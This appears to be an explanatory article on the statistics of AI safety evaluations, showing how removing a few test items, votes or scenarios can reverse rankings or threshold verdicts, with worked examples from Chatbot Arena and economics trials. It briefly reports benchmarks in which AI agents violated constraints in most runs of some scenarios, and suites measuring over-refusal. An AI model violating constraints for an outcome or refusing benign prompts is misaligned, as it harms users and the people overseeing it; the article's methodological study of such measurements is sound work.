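# How a handful of test items can drive conclusions in AI safety evaluations

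## Test items, scores and conclusions in AI safety evaluations

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks large language models by human vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held first and second place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting two of those votes reversed the order of the two models.

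An AI safety evaluation is structured much like that leaderboard. Evaluators put a model through a set of tests, score its behaviour, reduce the scores to one number or a few, and draw a conclusion such as "model A misbehaves less than model B" or "this model is below the danger threshold". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence. A conclusion that would reverse if a few tests were left out is weaker support for a release decision than it appears to be.

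### From items to scores

An item is one scored unit of an evaluation: a question, a task, or one human vote between two answers. A suite is the whole set of items or scenarios behind a reported result, and a subtest is a named part of a suite with its own score, such as one subject or one dataset. Usage elsewhere varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It calls a single question a "test item", with "sample" and "example" as synonyms, and calls the whole set an "evaluation", where many researchers would say "benchmark".

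Some safety suites consist of scenarios. A scenario is a constructed situation, such as a simulated workplace, in which evaluators run a model many times to see whether it misbehaves. The runs share wording and setting, so a hundred runs of one scenario provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety suites. A judge scores each answer 1 or 0. On AdvBench, a suite of 520 harmful requests, the judge is a program that looks for certain strings of text, while on HarmBench it is another language model. A refusal scores 1 on AdvBench, but on OR-Bench-Hard, whose 1,318 prompts look harmful but are benign, an answer scores 1. Models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so anyone who averages the two scores has to decide how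 much weight to give each.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took one answer per item. Evaluators who take several need a rule for combining them, such as the mean, a majority vote, or "pass@k", which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. These rules measure different things, so a model can look reliable under one and erratic under another.

### From scores to a conclusion

The usual summary number is the mean, which for pass/fail items is the share passed. Evaluators concerned with risk may prefer a worst-case figure. A plain mean weights every item equally, so one item moves the score by 5 percentage points in a 20-item suite and by less than a tenth of a point on the much larger OR-Bench-Hard. More elaborate summaries, such as the ratings that Chatbot Arena computes from its votes, weight items unequally, so a large suite offers less protection against a few items dominating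 the score. Readers can seldom check whether this has happened, because evaluators routinely discard the item-level results once they have the total. This is the central complaint of the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

A conclusion is a claim that evaluators draw from the scores. It can be a ranking of models, a significant difference, a finding that a model did or didn't pass a threshold, or a trend. "Reversed" means something different for each type of conclusion.

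Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranked its Mythos 5.1 below Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour, describing it as a "slight regression", and above Mythos 5, describing it as an improvement. A ranking reverses when the model that was behind moves ahead.

Calling a difference significant makes the stronger claim that the gap is too large to put down to luck in the choice of items. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, a study of economics research, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) distinguish three ways such a claim can fail: the gap changes sign, the gap loses its significance, or a significant gap appears in the opposite direction. Losing significance is normally the easiest to bring about, so a statement that "four items reverse the result" means little unless the author specifies which of the three is meant.

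A threshold conclusion places a model above or below a cutoff score, and it reverses when the model's score crosses that cutoff. Risk levels work similarly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. When a risk level is based on judgement as well as scores, nobody can compute exactly which items it depends on.

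Some trends are very hard to reverse by removing test items. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. If the items are the same in both years and the score is a plain mean, cancelling that gain would require removing about 30% of the items, all of them ones that only the newer model solves. Cancelling a three-point lead between two models would require removing only about 3% of the items in the same way.

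### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and bootstrap

The usual methods for estimating uncertainty treat the items in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. Miller (2024) works out the formulas for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the items drawn and the score the model would get on the whole population of items. For pass/fail items it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share passed and n is the number of items. If a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests, its score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Halving the error would take 800 requests.

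A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 85.8% to 94.2%. If evaluators repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the population score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The method also gives intervals that are too narrow when items come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

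The p-value of a gap between two models is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In a hypothetical comparison by Miller, one model passes 83.6% of 164 coding problems and the other passes 86.7%, a lead of five problems. The gap of 3.1 percentage points has a standard error of 2.1 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.14, so it is not significant.

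The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by repeated resampling. A computer draws a new suite of the original size from the existing items, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the result for each of many such suites, and the spread of these results estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple means. It is useful for more complicated summaries, and Chatbot Arena reports bootstrap intervals around its ratings.

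### Fresh items, missing items, and the same items run again

Someone who doubts a conclusion may be asking any of three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Standard errors, confidence intervals, p-values and the bootstrap all address whether a result would change with a fresh random sample of items. Whether this sampling variation matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST announced in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

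An analyst can test how much a result depends on a few items by removing the ones whose absence would change it most. This can overturn a result that usually survives the removal of many more items at random. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leading model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. When they chose which votes to delete, two were enough to displace it. Broderick and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profits was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Removing one household made it positive, and removing 15 made it positive and significant.

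Making a suite bigger mostly doesn't stop a small share of its items from driving the conclusion. Suppose model A passes one percentage point more of a suite than model B, and the two models get different results on a fifth of the items. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. With 100,000 items, the standard error is 0.14 points, so the lead is seven standard errors and highly significant. But in both suites, removing as few as 1% of the items would bring the models level, which is 10 items in the small suite and 1,000 in the large one. Broderick and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the share depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the individual data points, a ratio that doesn't improve as data accumulate.

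Broderick and colleagues give two answers to the objection that removing the worst possible items is an unfair test because real data never go missing in such a damaging pattern. Data do go missing or get garbled in ways that are not random, and people apply results to situations that differ a little from the one studied. Broderick makes the second point about leaderboards in MIT's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). If first place depends on two or three votes, a buyer can't assume that the winner will keep winning in actual use. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping such results but treating them as less likely to carry over to other populations, which seems about right for AI evaluations too. They also found that some results pass the check even when 5% or 10% of the data are removed.

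A model's score on a safety evaluation can change even when the test items stay the same. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three different language models judge 141 model responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Adding items does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, points out that even with everything held the same, a model that picks its words with some randomness can have scores that differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

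Evaluators can find out whether a handful of test items drives a conclusion by checking whether the conclusion holds without them. A conclusion can depend on a few items even when the confidence interval is narrow and a second run gives the same result.

### Why safety suites are exposed

Good test items take time and money to write by hand, and researchers have questioned the quality of items that language models write. The eight suites that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied have between 200 and 1,318 items each, and a final score can be based on even fewer. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for this tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the reported result, which leaves 40 to 60 items in a 200-item suite. Scenarios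 take more work to build than single questions, and there are usually fewer of them.

Many items in a suite also don't help distinguish models, because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to drop 188 of 5,255 items because they had gone unanswered or all the models scored alike on them. For several of the suites, they could recover a model's full score from roughly ten items, picked one at a time to suit the model. Removing a few items changes little if the others duplicate those ten, but if every model passes the others, the comparison rests on far fewer items than the size of the suite suggests.

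Leading models also often score close together. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 rating points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, and that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on some tests of professional work, such as tax and legal reasoning. These are capability tests, but on a 200-item safety suite, a 3-point gap would amount to six items.

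The last difficulty is that the behaviours evaluators most want to catch are rare. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so on one in 2,000. Suppose evaluators try 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and see no harmful output. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it slightly favours the lower rate. If one of the 520 prompts produces harm, the ratio becomes 1.54, so a single item is enough to make the evidence favour the higher rate instead. The problem goes away for more common harms. When the choice is between one prompt in 100 and one in 200, a test with no harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and a test with one harmful output still favours it by a factor of about 7.

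## Removing one item at a time

Leave-one-out analysis is the simplest check on whether a conclusion depends on particular items. An analyst removes one item from the suite, recomputes the result on the rest, puts the item back, and repeats this for every item. A 200-item suite gives 200 recomputed results. An item's influence is the difference between the result without it and the original result. The analysis uses existing item-level scores, so nobody has to run a model again.

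For an average gap between two models, a short formula gives every influence at once. Let dᵢ be model A's score on item i minus model B's, and let D be the mean of these differences over all n items. The differences add up to nD. Without item i they add up to nD − dᵢ, spread over n − 1 items, so removing item i changes D by

(D − dᵢ)/(n − 1).

A's average lead shrinks if the analyst removes an item on which A's lead was larger than average, and grows if the lead on that item was smaller than average. Removing the items furthest from the average changes the lead most.

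Statisticians had this idea long before anyone tested language models. Maurice Quenouille began developing it in 1949, and John Tukey expanded it in 1958 and named it the jackknife. The jackknife uses the spread of all n recomputed results to estimate a standard error. For a plain mean, this is exactly the usual standard error. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, looked at the recomputed results separately and measured how far a fitted regression moves when one data point is removed. An odd-looking data point isn't necessarily one that the conclusion depends on. In one example, which uses employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year that fitted the regression worst was 1956, but removing it would have made little difference. The most influential year was 1951.

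### Plain accuracy

Suppose two models take a 200-item pass/fail test. A passes 150 items and B passes 138, so A leads by 12 items, or 6 percentage points. Both models pass 132 of the items and both fail 44. The other 24 are discordant items, which only one model passes. A passes 18 of them and B passes 6.

A's score minus B's is 1, 0 or −1 on each item, so the 200 recomputed leads take only three values. Removing an item that only A passed lowers A's lead to 5.5 points, and removing one that only B passed raises it to 6.5 points. Removing any of the other 176 items barely changes it.

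Reversing the order takes many more removals. If the analyst removes 12 of A's 18 items, the models tie at 138 passes out of 188. A thirteenth removal puts B ahead, 138 to 137. The reversal count, which is the smallest number of items whose removal reverses the conclusion, is therefore 13, and the reversal fraction is 13/200, or 6.5%. (A's lead would stop being statistically significant well before that.)

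The same reasoning applies to any pass/fail comparison. Removing an item that only A passed cuts A's lead by one item, and no removal can cut it by more. If A leads by g items, it takes g removals to produce a tie and g + 1 to reverse the order. The exception is when B passes no item that A fails, in which case removals can tie the models but can't put B ahead.

So for plain accuracy, the reversal count is the gap in items plus one. Anyone who knows the two scores and the size of the suite can work it out, though "thirteen items out of 200" may be easier to picture than "6 percentage points".

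The reversal count also doesn't show how many items the two models disagree on. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares a Phi model and a DeepSeek model that differ by 14 correct answers out of 5,761. The reversal count is 15, about 0.26% of the items. The models disagree on 2,158 items; the leader alone got 1,086 of these right, and the other model alone got 1,072. A second pair of models could have the same 14-item gap but disagree on only 16 items, 15 in favour of the leader and one against. Their reversal count would also be 15, but a split of 15 to 1 is strong evidence that the leader is better on items like these, while a split of 1,086 to 1,072 is hardly any evidence.

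### Uneven leads

Removing items is more informative when the size of the lead varies between items. Suppose evaluators average the percentage scores from ten subtests. A leads by 20 points on one subtest and trails by 1 point on each of the other nine, so its mean lead is 1.1 points. Removing the subtest A leads on changes that mean by (1.1 − 20)/9, or −2.1 points, which puts B ahead by 1 point, so the reversal count is one.

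If A led by 1.1 points on all ten subtests, the mean would be the same, but every influence would be zero. A would stay ahead however many subtests the analyst removed, as long as one was left. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell the two cases apart. In the uneven case, the standard error across subtests is 2.1 points, nearly twice the lead. A reader who saw it would have a sign that the lead is uncertain, but wouldn't know that one subtest is responsible.

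*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a result close to the uneven case. One model beat another on correctness by almost 70 percentage points in one of six scenarios and tied with it in four. That one scenario adds nearly 12 points to the winner's average lead. Removing it wouldn't reverse the order, because the winner wasn't behind in any of the other five, but any remaining lead would come from just one other scenario.

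*Position* (Oh, 2026) computes the reversal fraction for pairs of models on ten public leaderboards. It calls this fraction the "breakdown point" and counts a tie as a reversal, so the 200-item example would need 12 removals instead of 13. Narrow leads survived when the model won consistently across tasks, while larger leads could be reversed when they came from a few outlying tasks.

Sorting the items is enough to find the exact reversal count for a mean. A has the higher mean as long as the differences add up to more than zero, and removing an item subtracts its difference from that total. Removing the k items with the largest differences lowers the total at least as much as removing any other k, so if it doesn't reverse the order, removing any other k won't either. The analyst therefore sorts the items by dᵢ, removes them from the largest down, and stops when the remaining total drops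 below zero. With differences of 9, 6, 2, 1, −3 and −5, the total is 10. Removing the 9 leaves 1, and removing the 6 as well leaves −5, so the reversal count is two.

Thresholds work the same way once the analyst subtracts the cutoff from every score. Suppose a rule allows harmful answers on at most 5% of items. A model that gives 11 harmful answers on 200 items (5.5%) fails, but it would pass if the analyst removed two of them. A model that gives 9 harmful answers (4.5%) passes, and the analyst would have to remove 21 harmless answers to make it fail. Both models are half a percentage point from the cutoff, but the failing verdict is far easier to overturn because a harmful answer, scored 1, is 0.95 above the cutoff, while a harmless answer, scored 0, is only 0.05 below it.

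### What makes items unequal

Graded scores can give some items more influence than others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) rates the severity of misconduct in each run from 0 to 5. When such ratings are averaged, a run where one model scores 5 and the other 0 adds five times as much to the gap between the models as a run where they score 1 and 0. The benchmark also counts runs that score 3 or more, which turns the ratings into pass/fail items. The count and the average can point in different directions. Models misbehaved more often as an education assistant than as a healthcare administrator (83% of runs against 79%), but the average severity was lower (2.58 against 3.25).

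Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse, because an error ten times as large then counts a hundred times as much. Oh compared the same forecasting models on the same datasets using absolute and squared errors. Removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer was enough to reverse the order of 57% of model pairs with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors.

Unequal weights have a similar effect. If evaluators average the subtest scores, an item in a 20-item subtest counts ten times as much as an item in a 200-item subtest. As long as the weights stay fixed, sorting items by weight times difference still gives the exact reversal count. If removing an item changes the weights of the others in its subtest, the method is no longer exact.

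Evaluators sometimes fit a curve or a statistical model to the scores. An item's influence then also depends on where it lies along the curve, so sorting the items once may not find the smallest set whose removal changes the conclusion.

Items may come in groups, such as the runs of one scenario or the questions about one passage. A flaw in the scenario or passage then affects every item in the group.

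### Leaving out a whole group

*AM-Bench* (2026), a suite that tests AI agents for misaligned behaviour, collects 25 responses from each model in each of its 35 scenarios, or 875 responses per model. Removing one response changes a model's misbehaviour rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points, which would change almost no conclusions. Removing one scenario, with all 25 of its responses, can change the rate by nearly 3 points.

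Leave-one-group-out analysis does this for each group in turn. If the groups are the same size, the earlier formula still holds, with D as the overall mean, dᵢ as the mean for group i, and n as the number of groups. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), which presents software for this kind of check, states the underlying principle that the unit of inference for clustered data is "not the observation but the cluster".

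The more scenarios differ, the more a single one can affect the results, and they can differ a lot. In the benchmark of constraint violations, researchers ran up to 12 models on two versions of each of 40 scenarios. The models misbehaved in 25% of the runs of a scenario about allocating healthcare resources, compared with 83% for the education assistant. A suite with more scenarios like the education assistant would make every model look worse, and could change their ranking if some models handle such scenarios better than others.

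The right group to remove depends on what the items have in common. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares content moderation models, drops each source dataset in turn. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, does the same with each of ten workloads. One configuration of agents beat another by 6.51 percentage points on one measure, and this lead ranged from 5.39 to 7.98 points as each workload was dropped. On a second measure, the lead was 7.73 points. It stayed positive whichever workload was dropped, but dropping either of two workloads extended its confidence interval to include zero.

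Results are harder to interpret when the groups differ in size. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) belongs to research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It pools 1,600 observations from four models and finds an association 5.19 standard errors from zero. The figure stays at 4.80 or above when any one of three models is left out. Without the fourth, GLM-5.3, it falls to 2.24, which is still significant (p = 0.025). But GLM-5.3 supplied 1,000 of the observations, and losing that much data would have cut the figure to about 3.2 even if the association were equally strong in all four models. Only the further drop from about 3.2 to 2.24 suggests that GLM-5.3 was unusual.

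A large influence isn't always a bad sign. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed whole benchmarks from a collection used to rank AI agents, and the estimated reliability of the ranking fell most without CORE-Bench Hard. Benchmarks contribute more than their share to a stable ranking when models differ widely on them and the particular tasks or software add little noise, so removing one takes away much of the information that separates the models.

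### Items that act together

A conclusion that holds when any one item is removed may still fail when two are removed. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI texts with human papers on 11 problems and recomputes each result with each problem left out in turn. None of the six qualities it measures changes sign, but the AI texts' deficit in generality ranges from 0.197 standard deviations down to 0.013, depending on which problem is left out. When the deficit is 0.013, the AI-minus-human differences for the ten remaining problems add up to only −0.13, so removing any second problem with a difference below −0.13 would put the AI texts ahead. Because each recomputed deficit is an average over ten problems, the range also implies that the differences for the two most extreme problems are 1.84 apart. With differences spread that widely, at least one of the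 remaining problems is probably below −0.13.

With a mean, an analyst can at least anticipate this by adding up the influences of single items, but that does not work for other summaries. Suppose evaluators report a model's worst result across 20 scenarios, and the model misbehaves in 80% of runs in two scenarios and in under 5% in the other 18. The worst-case figure is 80%, and removing either bad scenario leaves it there because the other remains. Leave-one-out analysis therefore gives every scenario an influence of zero, even though removing both bad scenarios brings the figure below 5%.

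Statisticians call this masking, when one influential data point hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces discussion of it back to 1980. Masking also happens when analysts fit a line to data. In a five-point example from *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026), the most influential single point isn't among the three whose joint removal changes the slope most. The opposite error, called swamping, makes a harmless point look influential because of other points in the data. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) warns that masking and swamping can make any leave-one-out measure ineffective when several points are influential, and recommends removing points in groups.

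When items are runs of the same scenario, the evaluators know the groups and can remove each group as a whole. Items that mask one another may have no visible connection, in which case the analyst has to search for the combination to remove.

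## Finding the smallest set of items that reverses a result

When a result is a plain average, sorting the items by their effect on it gives the exact number that must be removed to reverse it. Many evaluators instead report a number, such as a rating or slope, from a statistical model fitted to all the scores at once. Removing one item from the data changes how much the remaining items affect the fit, so sorting them once may give the wrong answer. For these results, the only sure way to find the smallest set is to try removing each item alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on until the result reverses.

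Trying every possible set soon becomes impractical. The 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. A computer that refitted the ratings once a second would take 52 years to try every pair and about a million years to try every triple. Huang, Burt and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 16 households in the microcredit trial in Mexico would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

Broderick and colleagues proposed a shortcut for estimating how far a result could move if an analyst removed the worst possible 1% of the data, or any other small share. They call this estimate the approximate maximum influence perturbation. An analyst fits the model once, sorts the data points by their estimated influence, and refits the model without the most influential ones to check the estimate. A version for leaderboards takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

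### Giving every item a weight

The shortcut gives every item a weight, which is 1 in the original analysis and 0 if the analyst removes the item. Weights can also fall in between, so a weight of 0.9 counts the item as nine-tenths of an item. The analyst can then calculate how fast the result changes as an item's weight moves away from 1. This rate is the item's influence score, and the formula for it is called an influence function.

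Suppose people cast 100 votes between two models, and A wins 55 to 45. One measure of A's lead is the natural logarithm of its win-to-loss ratio, ln(55/45) = 0.2007, which would be zero in a tie. If one of A's wins has weight w, the lead is ln((54 + w)/45). The influence score of each win is the rate at which this lead rises with w at w = 1, which is 1/55, or about 0.0182. Each loss has a score of −1/45.

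Removing a win lowers its weight by 1, so the method predicts that removing k wins lowers A's lead by k/55. After eleven removals, the predicted lead is still 0.0007, so a reversal should take twelve. Eleven are actually enough, because they leave A with 44 wins against 45. The estimate is too high here because the method assumes that each removal lowers the lead by the same amount, while the actual drop grows with each removal.

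The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the model to all the items.
2. Compute each item's influence score for the result in question.
3. Sort the items, starting with those whose removal should push the result furthest towards reversal.
4. Go down the list, adding up the predicted changes, until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
5. Remove those items, refit the model, and see whether the conclusion really reverses.

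The second step needs a formula. Most standard methods of fitting a model choose its parameters θ by solving an equation of the form

Σ wₙ G(θ, dₙ) = 0,

where dₙ is the data for item n, wₙ is its weight, and G measures how hard the item pulls on the parameters and in which direction. At the fitted values, the pulls cancel out. If one item gets slightly more weight, its extra pull upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the pulls cancel again. The size of the shift is

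dθ/dwₙ = −[Σ ∂G(θ, dₘ)/∂θ]⁻¹ G(θ, dₙ),

where the sum runs over all items m. The part in square brackets measures how strongly the whole dataset resists a change in the parameters. It is the same for every item, so the computer has to work it out only once. (With several parameters it is a matrix, and the −1 means its inverse.)

The conclusion usually depends on a function φ of the parameters θ, such as the difference between two ratings. An item's influence score ψₙ is the derivative of φ multiplied by the shift in θ. Removing a set of items changes φ by approximately the negative of the sum of their scores.

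For an average, this nearly reproduces the leave-one-out formula. G is the item's score minus the average, the part in brackets is −n, and the predicted effect of removing item i is (D − dᵢ)/n. The exact effect is (D − dᵢ)/(n − 1).

Analysts can also check whether removing items would make a positive result lose its significance. They set φ to the lower end of the confidence interval, which is the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors, and look for the items whose removal would bring φ down to zero. The derivative of φ accounts for the change in the standard error as well as the change in the estimate.

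The method requires a result that changes smoothly with the weights. It does not work for the worst result across 20 scenarios, for example, because a slight change in one scenario's weight normally leaves that result unchanged.

Refitting is essential even when the result is smooth. Broderick and colleagues pooled seven microcredit trials and estimated how much the effect of the loans varied between countries. They predicted that removing a chosen 0.5% of the data points would lower the logarithm of this variation from −2.3 to −4.1, but when they refitted without those points, it rose to −0.15. Such predictions tend to go wrong for quantities with a natural limit, such as a variance, which cannot fall below zero. Nearly all their other predictions held up.

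### Small standard errors and sensitive results

The Mexican trial compared households given greater access to small loans with households without it. The estimated effect on business profit was −$4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing a single household was predicted to raise the estimate by $4.95, enough to change its sign. When Broderick and colleagues removed that household and refitted the model, the estimate was +$0.40, as predicted. The standard error fell to $3.19, so this household accounted for roughly 70% of the estimated variance.

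This example is memorable but not very worrying. The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so nobody should have relied on its sign.

The same paper's analysis of health insurance in Oregon is more troubling. In 2008, the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public insurance programme, and researchers surveyed about 23,700 people a year later. They estimated that having the insurance raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the estimate was 5.5 standard errors above zero. Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative. Removing 219 people, under 1% of the sample, made it negative and statistically significant.

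Excluding extreme values beforehand doesn't necessarily prevent a few data points from driving a result. Researchers studying cash payments to poor households in Mexico excluded households with very high consumption, and found that the payments also raised consumption among ineligible neighbours. In the last period of the study, this effect was no longer statistically significant after Broderick and colleagues removed three households. The effect on the poor households themselves was much more robust, and changing its sign took 697 removals, or 6.6% of the sample.

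Broderick and colleagues give a general rule that compares signal with noise. It shows how a result can be several standard errors from zero and still depend on less than 1% of the data. The signal, Δ, is how far the result has to move for the conclusion to reverse. The noise, σ, measures the spread of the influence scores, scaled so that it doesn't automatically shrink as the dataset grows. The usual standard error is σ/√N, where N is the number of items.

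A positive lead is therefore statistically significant if

Δ/σ > 1.96/√N,

and the method predicts that removing a share α of the items can reverse it if

Δ/σ ≤ T.

T depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of influence scores. For α = 1%, which researchers commonly use as the dividing line, T is about 0.027 if the scores follow a bell curve, and it is at most 0.0995 for any distribution.

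As N grows, the smallest significant lead, 1.96/√N, shrinks towards zero, but T, the largest lead that removing 1% of the items can reverse, settles at a fixed value. If the data follow a bell curve, the two are equal at about 5,400 items. In any larger dataset, a lead can be significant and still be reversible by removing 1% of the items. With as many items as Chatbot Arena has votes, removing 1% could reverse leads of up to about 6 standard errors.

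Even with T at its maximum of 0.0995, a suite needs about 390 items before removing 1% of them can reverse a significant lead. Many safety suites are smaller. For them, the confidence interval is the stricter test of which model is ahead, and searching for influential items adds less than it would for a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes. However, if a p-value is only just below 0.05, removing a single item may make the result lose significance in a suite of any size.

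A finding of *no* significant difference becomes easier to overturn as the data grow. Making it significant requires moving the estimate by a few standard errors at most, which is a very small change in a large dataset. In the microcredit trials in Bosnia and India, removing one household made an insignificant effect significant. Similarly, if an evaluator runs a very large suite and reports no significant increase in misbehaviour, removing a tiny share of the items could change that conclusion, even if the increase is too small to matter.

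### Rankings built from votes

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also used for sports. Every competitor i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins 95%. A computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score. Chatbot Arena counts each decisive vote as two wins for the winner and each tie as one win for each model. Because the computer fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can also shift the score of a third.

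For a decisive vote, the pull G is proportional to y − p. Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is its probability of winning according to the fitted scores, so more surprising results have a stronger pull. If the fitted scores give a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls the strong model's score up in proportion to 0.05, while a loss pulls it down in proportion to 0.95, which is 19 times as much.

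*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether the group of top k models on a leaderboard could change. The group can change only if a model inside it falls behind a model outside it, so the algorithm checks such pairs, starting with those whose scores are closest. For each pair, it computes the influence of every vote on the gap between the two models, including votes that involved neither model. It then removes the most influential votes, up to a set limit, and refits all the scores. It stops as soon as a pair swaps places.

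They ran the check on several leaderboards and, for comparison, on professional basketball and tennis results. Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and Search Arena are offshoots of Chatbot Arena for questions about images, questions about web development, and questions answered with the help of a web search. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions, each with follow-ups, written to separate models by ability. The counts below come from the final version of the paper, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

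| Dataset | Judge | Removals that change first place | Share of dataset | Removals that change the top group, using bootstrap intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
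| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 40 or 96 |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 |

First place on Chatbot Arena was harder to change than the top ten or the top twenty, where removing one item was enough. Changing the top five took three removals.

The percentages can mislead because the datasets differ in size. Tennis looks far more stable than basketball, but its 2.2% is six matches, while basketball's much smaller percentage is 17 games because the data cover the league's whole history.

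MT-bench was much more stable than the crowdsourced AI leaderboards, and Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also much more stable when a language model did the judging. The questions may well help, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top models may simply have been further apart in performance.

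The last column of the table uses a different kind of ranking, which the operators of Chatbot Arena publish and which allows for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire 95% bootstrap interval lies above its own. Several models can therefore share first place. The column gives the number of removals that were enough to bring a model into this top group or push one out. (For MT-bench with a language model as judge, the paper reports 40 removals but also 4% of the votes, which would be 96.)

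On Chatbot Arena, the count rises from 2 to 29, which is still only 0.05% of the votes. But shared ranks aren't always more stable. On Search Arena, changing the leader took 61 removals, while changing the top group took only 25.

In both votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to write Python code that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that stopped partway through. The other had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B in which many of the ideas had little to do with C++. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 lost, but it must have been the runner-up, because removing a model's losses can only help it.

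Huang, Shen and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer each time. They suggest that such votes are outliers. But the formula gives upsets the most influence, so we would expect these votes to be upsets whether or not they were mistaken. The two prompts may not be special either. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the two competitors and the result, so any other loss to the same opponent would have had exactly the same influence.

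### Are near-tied models bound to swap?

If two models have almost the same score, nearly any change to the data can reverse their ranking. The two-vote result may show only that first and second place were nearly tied.

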